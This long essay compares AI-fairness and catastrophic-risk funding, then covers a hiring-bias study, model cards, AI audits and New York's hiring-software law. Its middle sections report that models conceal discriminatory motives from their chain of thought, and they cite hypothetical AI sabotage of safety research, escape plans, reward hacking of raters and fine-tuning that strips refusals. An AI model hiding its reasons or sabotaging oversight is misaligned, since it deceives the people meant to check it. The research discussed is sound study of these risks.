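Gebru opened the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on 2 December 2021, a year after leaving Google, with $3.7 million in funding. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) names the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center as funders. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR* (2021) also names the Rockefeller Foundation. The foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) lists nearly $200,000 for DAIR and $300,000 for Black in AI. DAIR began as a project of the nonprofit Code for Science and Society, according to SiliconANGLE (2021), and planned to incorporate separately.

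None of DAIR's five funders focuses on catastrophic risk. In its announcement, DAIR promises independence from big technology companies and doesn't mention effective altruism. So a prominent critic could raise millions of dollars elsewhere, but the announcement doesn't show that she had turned anyone down.

Gebru was wary of depending even on foundations she liked. In Communications of the ACM's *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, she said that most of DAIR's grants were unrestricted but might not last. She wanted the institute to earn some of its own income, possibly from consulting, so that it could lose a funder without much harm and would not start "catering to a specific group of funders".

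### The case for refusing

The most practical reason to refuse the money is that researchers can come to depend on the funder. Gebru wrote in a Guardian article, quoted by Tech Brew, that if she antagonised a potential funder, she would put her colleagues' jobs at risk as well as her own. The risk is greater when the researcher already disputes the donor's views. A fairness institute that relied on Coefficient Giving's money might hesitate to publish an attack on longtermism, even if nobody there had asked it to hold back.

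Another worry is that a grant lends the donor legitimacy. Crary calls some philanthropy reputation laundering and argues that longtermism lets AI companies present their race to build AGI as a gift to humanity. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites work describing technology companies' support for AI ethics research as a way to improve their public image. A fairness researcher might expect a catastrophic-risk funder to benefit in the same way. No one knows how much credibility a single grant adds, but a funder with hundreds of other grantees probably gains little from one more.

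Even without attaching conditions, a donor can also change what researchers study. *The Grey Hoodie Project* argues that large funders effectively decide which research happens. For example, Muehlhauser's rule that governance grants should help with transformative AI would give a researcher who studies errors in welfare software a reason to study the most advanced language models instead.

Some people object to where the money came from. Bankman-Fried's came from a fraudulent exchange, and Moskovitz's from Facebook, whose products many AI ethics researchers criticise. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that longtermism appeals to billionaires because it doesn't require them to give up their fortunes or put right what they do to their own workers. But DAIR took money from the Ford and Rockefeller foundations, whose fortunes came from cars and oil. The best defence of treating these funders differently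 is that a living donor with shares in an AI company, unlike Henry Ford, has a stake in what researchers find out about AI. That would make the objection mostly about conflicts of interest rather than how the money was made.

### Would refusing leave the agenda to others?

The usual argument against refusing a grant is that the donor will give the money to somebody else, probably somebody who cares less about fairness. Researchers who refuse would also give up what they could have done with the money. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* cites a 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby, which found that academics with industry funding published more and could examine more novel topics. But companies may choose researchers who are already productive, so the funding may not explain the difference.

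A $500,000 grant from Coefficient Giving to a fairness institute would equal about 0.14% of what the funder committed to AI safety in 2025, but 14% of DAIR's founding money, so refusing it would affect the institute's budget far more than the funder's. If the Ford Foundation gave the institute the same amount instead, the institute would be no worse off, but Ford would have $500,000 less for other fairness groups unless it increased its budget. So the reply is right that refusals usually leave AI ethics research with less money.

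It is less convincing about influence. A grantee who receives 0.14% of a donor's money is unlikely to change the donor's priorities by accepting it. Gebru joined Google in 2018 hoping to change it from within, and her employment there ended less than three years later. The comparison is imperfect because an employer has more control over an employee's papers than a donor usually has over a professor's.

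A public refusal can pressure a donor that needs researchers' goodwill. Google recruits from universities, and at a staff meeting after the protests, its managers described changes to its internal rules on research and publication. But nearly 2,700 employees had also signed a letter about Gebru's departure, so it is hard to say how much the refusals contributed. Catastrophic-risk funders don't need to hire fairness researchers, so they would probably feel less pressure.

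Quietly refusing money protects a researcher's independence but does little to influence the donor. Unrestricted grants from several funders would give her much of the same protection without the loss of money. Stark acknowledged that many people couldn't afford to turn down an award as he did, and his department had enough money for him to manage without it.

### Critics who wanted to stay within reach of the money

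Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, both existential-risk researchers, published a paper in 2021 arguing that their field lacked a rigorous and safe method. Before publishing it, they had worried that effective-altruist funders might stop supporting them and their institutions. In a post about the paper, Cremer said it had gone through 28 drafts and more than 20 reviewers, and described losing friends and mentors.

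Cremer wrote that some people had tried to stop the paper, largely because they feared offending major funders. They were often senior scholars, who said privately that criticizing the movement's central figures could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer said she didn't know whether they were right. Her account is good evidence that researchers feared the funders, but it doesn't show that any funder made a threat.

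William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, replied that he would be excited to fund in-depth criticism of the movement and asked people to send him proposals. A junior researcher might still doubt that every grantmaker felt the same way. Cremer wanted structural changes instead, including smaller funding bodies, protection for whistleblowers and less reliance on technology billionaires.

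She and Kemp were not AI ethics researchers and did not refuse any money. If people inside the movement were afraid to criticise it, outsiders who had already criticised it publicly may have seen no point in applying.

### People who never apply

Stark's refusal is on record only because he applied a few days before Gebru left Google. Had she left a month earlier, he would probably never have applied. Google's figure of one refusal in more than 6,500 grants leaves out everyone who decided not to apply.

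The same problem affects catastrophic-risk funders. In a hypothetical group of 100 fairness researchers who could all use a grant, 40 have never heard of the fund, 30 think its scope statement excludes them, and 20 object to the donor. The other 10 apply and one succeeds. The published list shows one grant and the fund's private files show a 10% success rate, but neither shows that 20 researchers objected to the donor.

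The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has collected real ones. If all 100 researchers had applied and succeeded at the same rate, they would have received ten grants instead of one. Of the nine missing grants, four are due to researchers not knowing about the fund, three to the scope statement and two to objections. Neither the funder's decisions nor a lack of interest among fairness researchers explains all nine.

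The causes also overlap. Some of the 20 might object to the donor because it has spent years funding only work on AGI, in which case its own choices helped cause the refusals.

Effective altruists have had a similar argument about criticism of their movement. One forum participant asked for examples, other than Cremer and Kemp, of critics who had suffered serious consequences or had hidden their names. Someone replied that there would be few examples because fear stops people from publishing. That may be true, but there would also be few examples if hardly anyone was afraid.

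A funder could learn more by making real offers. It could choose 100 fairness researchers and offer a random half of them an unrestricted grant in its own name. The other half would get the same offer through a general foundation they already trusted, and would learn who the original donor was before signing. The difference in how many people in each group declined to discuss the offer would show how much the funder's name alone puts researchers off. Withdrawals from the second group after learning the donor's identity would show how many object strongly enough to give up the money.

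## Which present-day harms do safety funders now support?

Safety funders now pay for some work on present harms, usually when they can also learn from it about more dangerous systems. They fund research on a harm more readily once researchers describe it as an alignment problem, in which an AI system does something its makers tried to prevent. That description shifts attention from the people harmed to the system's behaviour. The clearest example is a study of biased hiring, which names its funder. Funding for work on flattery, emotional dependence and concentration of power is much harder to trace.

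### Biased hiring

Economists have long measured discrimination by sending employers near-identical résumés under different names. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan did this in a well-known 2003 paper, "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" By 2023, researchers had applied the method to language models and found that simply telling the models not to discriminate removed most of the bias.

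In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic tested whether telling language models not to discriminate still worked in conditions closer to those of a real company. They took 111 information technology résumés, varied the names to signal race and gender, and had the models decide whom to interview. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination.

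With a plain prompt, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in four open models, which anyone can download. The gaps grew to as much as 12 points when Karvonen and Marks added the name, location and culture statement of a real company, such as Meta or General Motors, and in some tests also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, one of the open models, grew from 2 points to 11.

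Commercial models did no better. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had Meta's details and could answer only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason in writing first, but returned with the instruction about the top 10%. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, for reasons that remain unknown. Karvonen and Marks suspected the talk of diversity in Meta's culture statement, but removing it made little difference. A reader of *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*, a post about the study on the forum LessWrong, suggested that the models may expect screening software at these companies to be biased, and imitate it. One of the researchers found this plausible but couldn't see why asking for the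 top 10% would then widen the gap.

### A test of hidden reasoning

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards an answer. Many safety researchers hope to catch a misbehaving model by reading this text, which works only if the text reflects the real reasons for the model's decisions.

Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for mentions of race or gender, first by keyword and then by having GPT-4o read it, and found none. They also picked out 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. Its reasoning on those résumés never mentioned race or gender either.

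Researchers usually test for hidden reasoning by planting a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B, and checking whether a model that follows the hint admits it. According to the LessWrong post, models often have admission rates of about 20% to 40%, so they can't be suppressing these admissions very strongly. Discrimination looks like a harder test because AI companies have trained their models to avoid it. A future system might likewise have learned never to write down a forbidden motive. The post gives the example of an AI that quietly sabotages the safety research it works on by choosing poor settings for an experiment or ignoring a promising idea.

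Bias has served the same purpose in other experiments. In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues trained a small model to decide loan applications by a crude rule, such as approving every Canadian. The model followed the rule but rarely gave nationality as a reason. The researchers used lending because they needed a bias they could easily detect, not out of concern about unfair lending. Models can also leave out their real reasons when no one is treated unfairly. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* describes models that argued for "yes" when asked whether X is bigger than Y, and again when asked whether Y is bigger than X.

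How far the hiring result applies to catastrophic risk is less certain. One LessWrong reader doubted that AI companies had much reason to remove this particular bias, since a gap in favour of women and Black applicants is less likely to embarrass them than the reverse. If so, the models may not have been suppressing anything their makers had trained against. Hiring decisions are also easy enough for a model to make without writing anything down, whereas a complicated plan to escape from a data centre might require written steps, as the LessWrong post acknowledges. The study is therefore good evidence that reading a model's reasoning can miss a quick preference, but much weaker evidence that it would miss a complicated plan.

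### Editing the bias out

Karvonen and Marks also found a way to reduce the bias. A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations separately for texts about white people and texts about Black people, then subtracted one average from the other. After some rescaling, the difference is a direction inside the model that tracks race. They did the same for gender.

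For any activation v, the projection ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along that direction. The edit replaces this number with b, the midpoint between the two groups:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Suppose the average position along u is 6 for white candidates and 2 for Black candidates, so the midpoint, b, is 4. Résumés at 7 and at 1 both move to 4. Everything the model represents at right angles to u stays the same. Karvonen and Marks made this change at every layer of the model and for every piece of text it read.

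The edit brought the gaps in the four open models below 2.5 points in every test, and typically below 1. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The edit also worked on résumés without names, where the only clue to race was membership in an alumni group at a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. Colleges differ in prestige as well as racial makeup, but an edit built from racial signals in a separate, artificial dataset still reduced the gap.

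For a safety funder, the hiring study is a rare practical success for interpretability. In its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical research, Coefficient Giving, then still Open Philanthropy, complained that interpretability had seldom beaten methods that don't alter or examine a model's internals, and it marked realistic uses of interpretability as one of its favourite topics. But the hiring study compared its edit to the model's internals only with written instructions. One of the researchers told LessWrong readers that they had not tried further training, so a simpler remedy might work just as well.

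Karvonen's acknowledgement thanks Open Philanthropy for a grant and the company Lambda for computing time. He doesn't say there what the grant was for or whether it came from the 2025 call. The acknowledgement shows that a safety funder's money supported someone who studied discrimination, but not that the funder wanted discrimination studied.

### What a fairness researcher would still ask

A fairness researcher would want to know which employers use these models, and how. As Karvonen and Marks acknowledge, the prompts in the study contained no detailed job descriptions. The models also only accepted or rejected candidates, while real screening software might rank them or pass its choices to a recruiter. The remedy involves editing the model's activations, which an employer who rents a commercial model usually can't do. The AI company would have to do it, and somebody would have to check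 that it had.

She would also ask about applicants the study left out. It compared Black applicants with white applicants and men with women, but did not cover other ethnic groups, age, disability or pregnancy. Its method could also miss a disadvantage to mothers, who take more career breaks than fathers. Each pair of résumés differed only in the demographic signal, so a model that marked down career breaks would treat both versions equally and pass the test.

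A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination needs evidence, but an employer could respond with a page of neutral-sounding reasons written by the model. The finding about hidden reasoning therefore matters at least as much to her as to a safety researcher. Editing the model helps later applicants but not her. For redress, she would also need a right to see the decision, someone to appeal to and perhaps compensation.

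Two people could hardly have extended the paper to cover employment law, so none of this is a fault in it. A problem arises if funders pay for the part that bears on future AI and nobody pays for the rest.

### Flattery and emotional dependence

Language models often tell users what they want to hear, a habit known as sycophancy. Safety researchers, several of them at Anthropic, did much of the early work on it, so the topic didn't come to their field from AI ethics. They attribute it to training, which makes answers that people rate highly more likely. If raters prefer praise to correction, the model learns to praise. A more capable model might learn to fool its raters about something serious, such as a fault in code they can't check themselves.

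Coefficient Giving included this worry in its 2025 call as "reward hacking of human oversight". It wanted to know when models trick people into giving them undeserved scores, and how serious the problem is. Research on flattery would fit, but the topic was not among the eight that Coefficient Giving favoured out of 21. The call also doesn't name recipients, so it isn't evidence that anyone received money to study flattery.

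A study of that kind treats the user mainly as an unreliable source of ratings. It would record that he gave a high score to bad advice about his savings, but it would not examine whether he followed the advice or how the company profits from a product that agrees with its customers.

People worried about emotional dependence on chatbots before AI safety was a field. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA at MIT in the 1960s, was troubled by how readily people confided in it. In alignment terms, the problem would be a badly chosen objective. A company trains a chatbot to keep people talking, and it does so at the expense of their sleep or friendships. This explanation leaves out why lonely people turn to a chatbot and what they lose when the company changes or withdraws it.

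No grant on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list is specifically for work on dependence. The closest is $468,000 in general support for the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against technology designed to capture people's attention. The list doesn't show how much of that, if any, went to work on chatbots. The OpenAI Foundation has promised money for mental health and for protecting young users, but it funds far more than preventing catastrophe.

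### Concentration of power

People in both fields worry that AI will give a few people too much power. Karnofsky's 2016 case for funding AI safety included a dictator who misuses the technology, and the MacArthur Foundation's president complains that companies and a few governments are deciding how AI develops. This harm doesn't fit the usual description of an alignment problem, because an AI system that obeyed its owners perfectly could make a coup easier by replacing the soldiers and officials whose cooperation they would otherwise need. Safety funders can support work on it because a permanent dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe.

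The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closest to openly funding work on AI and the concentration of power. Its Freedom Track invited applicants to address AI's potential to concentrate authority and entrench tyranny, and its Fairness Track invited work against concentrating wealth and power to benefit "only a privileged few". In 2025 the fund recommended $103,000 for Forethought Research, which has studied how a small group could use AI to seize power, but again as general support.

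A focus on coups leaves out more ordinary kinds of power. For example, a warehouse worker loses some control over her life when her employer's software sets her pace, even though this doesn't threaten the constitution. In its own, broader description, the fund warns that people with advantages may use AI to cement their position and shift its burdens onto those who are already disadvantaged.

### What the Fairness Track paid for

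The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls a society fair when "morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's life chances". A biased hiring model would violate this standard. The fund calls fairness both a moral imperative in its own right and an indispensable stepping stone to reducing future risks. In 2018, the Future of Life Institute required each applicant to show that their project was a stepping stone to safe AGI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund instead makes the link to future risks itself, for fairness work as a whole.

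Its three evaluators for 2025 were Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár, who measured how rarely the two fields discuss each other, and Irene Solaiman, who works on AI policy. They recommended about $1.8 million for 21 recipients. Nine of these received more than $100,000 from the track, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund:

| Recipient | From the Fairness Track | From the whole round |
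|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $318,000 | $756,000 |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | $195,000 | $195,000 |
| FAR AI | $170,000 | $919,000 |
| Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab, Cornell | $170,000 | $170,000 |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $154,000 | $311,000 |
| BERI-CLTC Collaboration | $141,000 | $141,000 |
| AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research | $131,000 | $328,000 |
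| Meaning Alignment Institute | $116,000 | $149,000 |
| Centre for AI Security and Access | $111,000 | $325,000 |

Wang's lab is the clearest case of AI ethics research. She co-wrote a study, cited by Karvonen and Marks, of language models that seem unbiased but still make biased associations. The other evaluators in the round recommended nothing for her lab, the AI & Democracy Foundation or the BERI-CLTC Collaboration. The grants to these three, worth $506,000 in total, are the best evidence that the track changed who got money. The rest of the track's budget went to organisations that other evaluators also supported, including the technical safety laboratory FAR AI.

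As in the early grant programmes, the share for fairness depends on what one counts. The track's evaluators accounted for 5% of the $34.33 million in the round. Applications aimed at fairness, alone or with freedom, received 42%, but applicants chose those labels themselves. Wang's lab received 0.5%.

The Fairness Track has also shrunk. In 2024 its evaluators recommended $2.26 million out of $19.01 million, or 12%, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. In 2025 they recommended less than the $2 million to $4 million the fund had expected, while the Freedom Track's evaluators, with the same expected budget, recommended $13.99 million. The fund has not dropped the subject, since the grant-search site Granted AI lists a separate Fairness round with a deadline of 24 June 2026.

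### The scope of Coefficient Giving's calls

Coefficient Giving's calls for AI safety work leave less room for present harms. In its technical call, it expected to spend about $40 million in five months and said it might ask applicants to connect their proposals to two concerns, AI agents of nearly human ability and superintelligence. A researcher with a study of biased hiring would therefore have good reason to present it as a study of hidden reasoning. Coefficient Giving was open to some work outside the call's 21 topics, and the call was only part of its technical spending, which came to over $150 million in 2025 according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

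Coefficient Giving's later *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a January 2026 deadline, sought projects that help mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Project Tailwind, its current search for people to found new organisations, has the same aim. *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators. An AI accident investigator could look into a wrongful rejection as well as a near-catastrophe. But *Build something important* lists only ideas meant to reduce potentially catastrophic risks, and invites founders to suggest others that could reduce them more.

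Coefficient Giving's global health work is the exception. Through *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, it offers $10 million to $30 million for work on large effects of AI that fall short of catastrophe, and explicitly separates this from its catastrophic-risk fund. Examples include tracking AI's effect on the incomes of content moderators and call-centre workers, and helping regulators in poorer countries oversee automated hiring.

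| Call | Money | A present harm qualifies if it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety, 2025 | About $40 million | Helps explain or control misaligned AI |
| AI governance, to January 2026 | Not stated | Bears on catastrophic risk |
| Project Tailwind, 2026 | Not stated | Bears on catastrophic risk |
| Global health, to August 2026 | $10–30 million | Affects health or income in a world transformed by AI |

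The global health call lets Coefficient Giving judge work on AI's social effects against other ways of helping people alive today, which it did not attempt in its early texts on AI risk. Its staff ask who benefits, by how much, at what cost and compared with what alternative. But they are looking ahead to a drastically changed world, and are very unlikely to fund research without a clear path to impact. An audit of today's hiring software might be a poor fit on both counts. Even at $30 million, the call is worth less than a tenth of what the organisation committed to AI safety in 2025.

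### New priorities or new examples?

The evidence suggests that Coefficient Giving's AI safety programme has kept the same priorities and is applying them to new examples. Every funding call from the programme is about catastrophic risk or misaligned AI, and none lists discrimination or emotional dependence as a separate topic. The hiring study fits these existing priorities. Coefficient Giving is also planning specifically for the possibility that transformative AI arrives soon, which leaves less time for anything else. The global health call is a real addition, but it belongs to a different programme with different aims.

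The Survival and Flourishing Fund has changed more, though most of its money still goes to older concerns. It added fairness to its aims, appointed evaluators who know the field and funded a laboratory that no other evaluator in the round supported. But the Freedom Track's largest recommendation, $1.56 million, went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for some 20 years. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of that track's evaluators, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he remained "primarily focused" on groups helping to ensure that AI does not kill everyone. He was one of twelve evaluators, but his track recommended nearly eight times as much as the Fairness Track.

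If safety funders paid for research on the questions that the hiring study left open, that would be stronger evidence that their priorities had changed. One such question is how rejected applicants could challenge a model's decision. The answer would teach a funder little about hidden reasoning or superintelligence, so a funder that paid for this research would have to care about the applicants.

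## Can auditing for present harms help govern catastrophic risks?

Audits for present harms offer useful lessons for governing catastrophic risks, because audits for either depend on good records, access to the system and an auditor the company doesn't control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields criticize poor transparency and weak governance. Some tools are already used for both. The long safety reports that AI companies publish, for example, grew out of a format fairness researchers invented. The tests themselves transfer less well, because auditors can count the women a hiring program rejects but have to assess catastrophic risks before any catastrophe has happened.

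### From model cards to system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with each trained model. Margaret Mitchell led the work at Google, and her co-authors included Timnit Gebru and Deborah Raji. They presented it at the 2019 Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency.

A model card lists a model's maker, intended uses, uses to avoid, underlying data and test results. Mitchell and her co-authors wanted developers to break the results down by group and by combinations of groups. To explain why, they used a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid said General Motors' hiring discriminated against Black women. The judges disagreed because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men.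 A card with one figure for women and another for Black people could similarly hide a model's poor results for Black women.

System cards cover the whole product, including the model inside it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the grounds that risk depends on how data, model and product fit together. For example, if a chatbot filters out some of the model's answers, testing the model alone won't show what users see.

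OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, as part of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In the card, OpenAI described its safeguards and acknowledged that they were "limited and remain brittle in some cases". Later cards included more tests for severe risks. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compares several of them with the original proposal.

| Document | Some of its main subjects |
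|---|---|
| Model card proposal, 2018 | Intended uses, data, results by group |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Convincing falsehoods, illicit advice, risky emergent behaviour, safeguards |
| GPT-5, 2025 | Biological and cyber risks, deception, flattery, attacks by outside testers |
| Claude 4.5, 2025 | Risks from AI agents, alignment, reward hacking, interpretability, welfare |

Companies write their own model cards and can leave things out. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model listed the percentage of training data from each source, including 67% from one web collection. Its card for Llama 2 mentioned only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources", according to *AI System Disclosures*, published by the US government agency NTIA. *AI Transparency Atlas* examined a sample of 100 model cards and found that more than 90% covered technical categories, but often fewer than half covered safety-critical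 ones.

User demand doesn't seem to make developers document their models more thoroughly. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that the popularity of open models explained less than 1% of the variation in how thorough their model cards were, and that the developer's own habits mattered more.

### What an outside audit needs

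A company's own report is more useful if an outsider can check it. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues looked for lessons in older audit systems, including those for company accounts, nursing homes and drug trials. They grouped the evidence by scope, independence, access, professional standards and action taken after an audit.

An audit's scope should be narrow enough to give a clear answer. "Is there bias?" is too vague, but an auditor can investigate whether an advertising platform breaks a particular section of the Fair Housing Act. A narrow audit can also mislead. The facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy for every demographic group, but accuracy does not show whether the company collected people's photographs lawfully.

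There is strong evidence that independent auditors are more rigorous. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the firms they inspected. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before.

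Every outside audit system in the survey gave auditors some confidential information, but outside investigators of AI often have to manage without it. Some also face legal threats, as when Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying its advertising. Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the most serious weakness in AI auditing. They point out that a company can allow an audit without handing over its model. In the US government's face recognition tests, for example, companies run their models through a special interface.

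Auditors also need shared standards and training. In one study, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made them more consistent. But very detailed rules can lead auditors to follow a checklist and miss unusual problems.

Audits only help if somebody acts on the results. Repeated audits showed that Facebook was still discriminating in job and housing advertisements after it had promised to stop. Raji and colleagues recommend a register of audit reports, with at least a summary available to the public or to people who apply to see it. They also describe how the US regulator of accounting firms keeps some criticisms private if a firm fixes the faults within 12 months, which gives the firm a reason to fix them.

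Most of this applies both to an audit of a hiring program and to an audit of a model that might help someone build a weapon. But it comes from other industries, and the five conditions may depend on one another. For instance, access may achieve little if the auditor isn't independent. The study acknowledges support from the Mozilla Foundation, the McGovern Foundation and the Algorithmic Justice League, among others. None of these is a catastrophic-risk funder, but the study would be useful to one.

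### Why questioning a model is not enough

*Gender Shades* needed no special access, because Buolamwini and Gebru could send portraits to the commercial products and record the answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors of advanced models need more. Max Tegmark and Marius Hobbhahn, both prominent in AI safety, were among the co-authors, and they published the paper at the fairness conference FAccT. They compare three main kinds of access:

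- Black-box access: the auditor can send inputs to the system and read its outputs.
- White-box access: the auditor can also study the model's internal workings and train it further.
- Outside-the-box access: the auditor can see how the company built and uses the system, including its training data and internal test results.

Black-box tests can prove that a fault exists but can't rule one out. Testers can't try every possible input, and a fault may appear only after an odd phrase that no tester thinks of. A company that knows the test questions can also train its model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

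Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, she can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With white-box access, she can also train a small program to predict, from the model's activations, whether a user has said he is conservative or liberal. If the program can't predict this, the model probably isn't keeping the information it would need to pander.

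White-box access also lets an auditor look for dangerous abilities that normally stay hidden. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, but a small amount of further training can undo this. An auditor who does that training herself can find out what the model would do if someone leaked it and removed its safeguards. Outside-the-box information, such as who rated the model's answers, helps her decide where to look. If the raters all came from one narrow group, she could test for that group's biases.

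Companies worry that such audits would leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests remotely without copying the model, or work in secure rooms on the company's premises under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. They acknowledge that tools for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect and that analyzing a large model thoroughly is still an open problem.

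### Reporting flaws between audits

An annual audit will miss many faults that users notice during the year. Raji and colleagues therefore propose a national incident reporting system where anyone could file a complaint about an algorithm. Regulators would use the complaints to decide what to audit, and could pay outsiders to examine products that attract many complaints. The United States already has reporting systems for drugs, medical devices and aviation. Complaints can be a good guide to what needs inspecting. Those about nursing homes, for example, predicted how the homes did at later inspections.

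But some people are less likely to complain than others. Residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods, for example, report fewer problems with their streets. A job applicant may not even know that software rejected her.

A shared system could take reports of both biased decisions and AI agents that escape from a test. The public would see few of the escapes, so those reports would have to come mostly from company staff, who would need protection from retaliation. Regulators have a precedent in the Federal Aviation Administration, which already investigates whistleblower disclosures.

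### New York's law on hiring software

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under its Local Law 144, employers that use certain software for hiring and promotion must get an independent audit every year, publish the results by sex and race, and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers some months later and found audits for 18 and notices from 13.

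The law allowed this because employers decide whether it applies to them. The law covers software only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion, such as a manager's. Two employers could use the same software, and only the one that gave its score more weight than any other factor would need an audit.

When an employer hasn't published an audit, outsiders can't tell whether it has broken the law. The employer may not use such software, may believe the law doesn't cover it, or may have done the audit and hidden the result. The study calls this "null compliance". Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit, since it might help someone suing them for discrimination. Such a lawsuit could cost much more than the fines, which could reach a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year.

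The audits that do appear can look better than they should. Their main measure is the impact ratio, the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the most successful group. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the New York law sets no minimum. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are selected, and 20 more applicants, all rejected, never stated their sex. The ratio for women is 0.8 if those 20 are left out, but it would be 0.67 if they were all women and 0.96 if they were all men.

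| Who the 20 are | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the audit | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 |
| All women | 50 of 100 | 40 of 120 | 0.67 |
| All men | 50 of 120 | 40 of 100 | 0.96 |

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found this problem in real reports. For *Auditing the Audits*, they collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and showed that many tools could fall below 0.8 depending on the missing data. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The rules also let auditors leave out some past data if they disclose it, and don't specify what access auditors should have or what evidence they should collect, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

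The city did little to catch weak audits. The state comptroller examined its enforcement in December 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. City officials had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. When the staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. City officials had also not consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. They have since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

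An audit law for the most advanced models could avoid some of these failures. A few well-known companies build them, so outsiders would notice a missing report. The law could also put the duty on the developer, which has the model and its training data. In New York the duty falls on employers, who mostly lease their software from a vendor, so neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect it. But if developers can decide what the law covers, a developer might conclude that a model used only by its own staff doesn't count. A regulator without technical staff could accept a poor safety audit as easily as New York accepted poor bias audits.

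### The audit measures of 2026

These problems are relevant to three American measures from 2026: Illinois's SB 315, California's register of AI auditors and the White House accord with AI companies. The first question about any state law like Illinois's is who decides which companies and models it covers.

A register of auditors can help maintain standards if the state removes those who do poor work. In food safety, for example, the Food and Drug Administration can withdraw an auditor's accreditation after an outbreak at a supplier the auditor had approved. But registration doesn't give an auditor access to a company's models, and a company that can choose from the register may pick the most lenient auditor.

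The White House accord is voluntary, so a company could sign it and ignore its auditor's findings without breaking any law. Publicity may be the only pressure available, so it matters whether auditors can publish their findings without the company's permission.

### Philanthropy and the Hugging Face investigation

Philanthropists can pay investigators so that they don't depend on the company they investigate. OpenAI brought in the outside groups Redwood Research and METR to examine the July 2026 Hugging Face breach. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan. This funding resembles the common fund that made environmental auditors more accurate, except that a philanthropist supplies the money and the company still chooses the investigators.

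That choice matters because a group that hopes for another invitation has some reason to be tactful, even if the company pays it nothing. Neither group can make OpenAI change anything. An investigation like this would be more independent if a regulator chose the investigators and decided what they could access, with philanthropists or a levy on AI companies covering the cost.

Investigators can also depend too much on a funder. METR reportedly avoided Open Philanthropy's money. If it still does, the two groups that examined the breach did not both rely on Open Philanthropy. Professional auditing firms, which David Sacks preferred to nonprofits, would avoid this problem, but the companies they audit would usually pay them.

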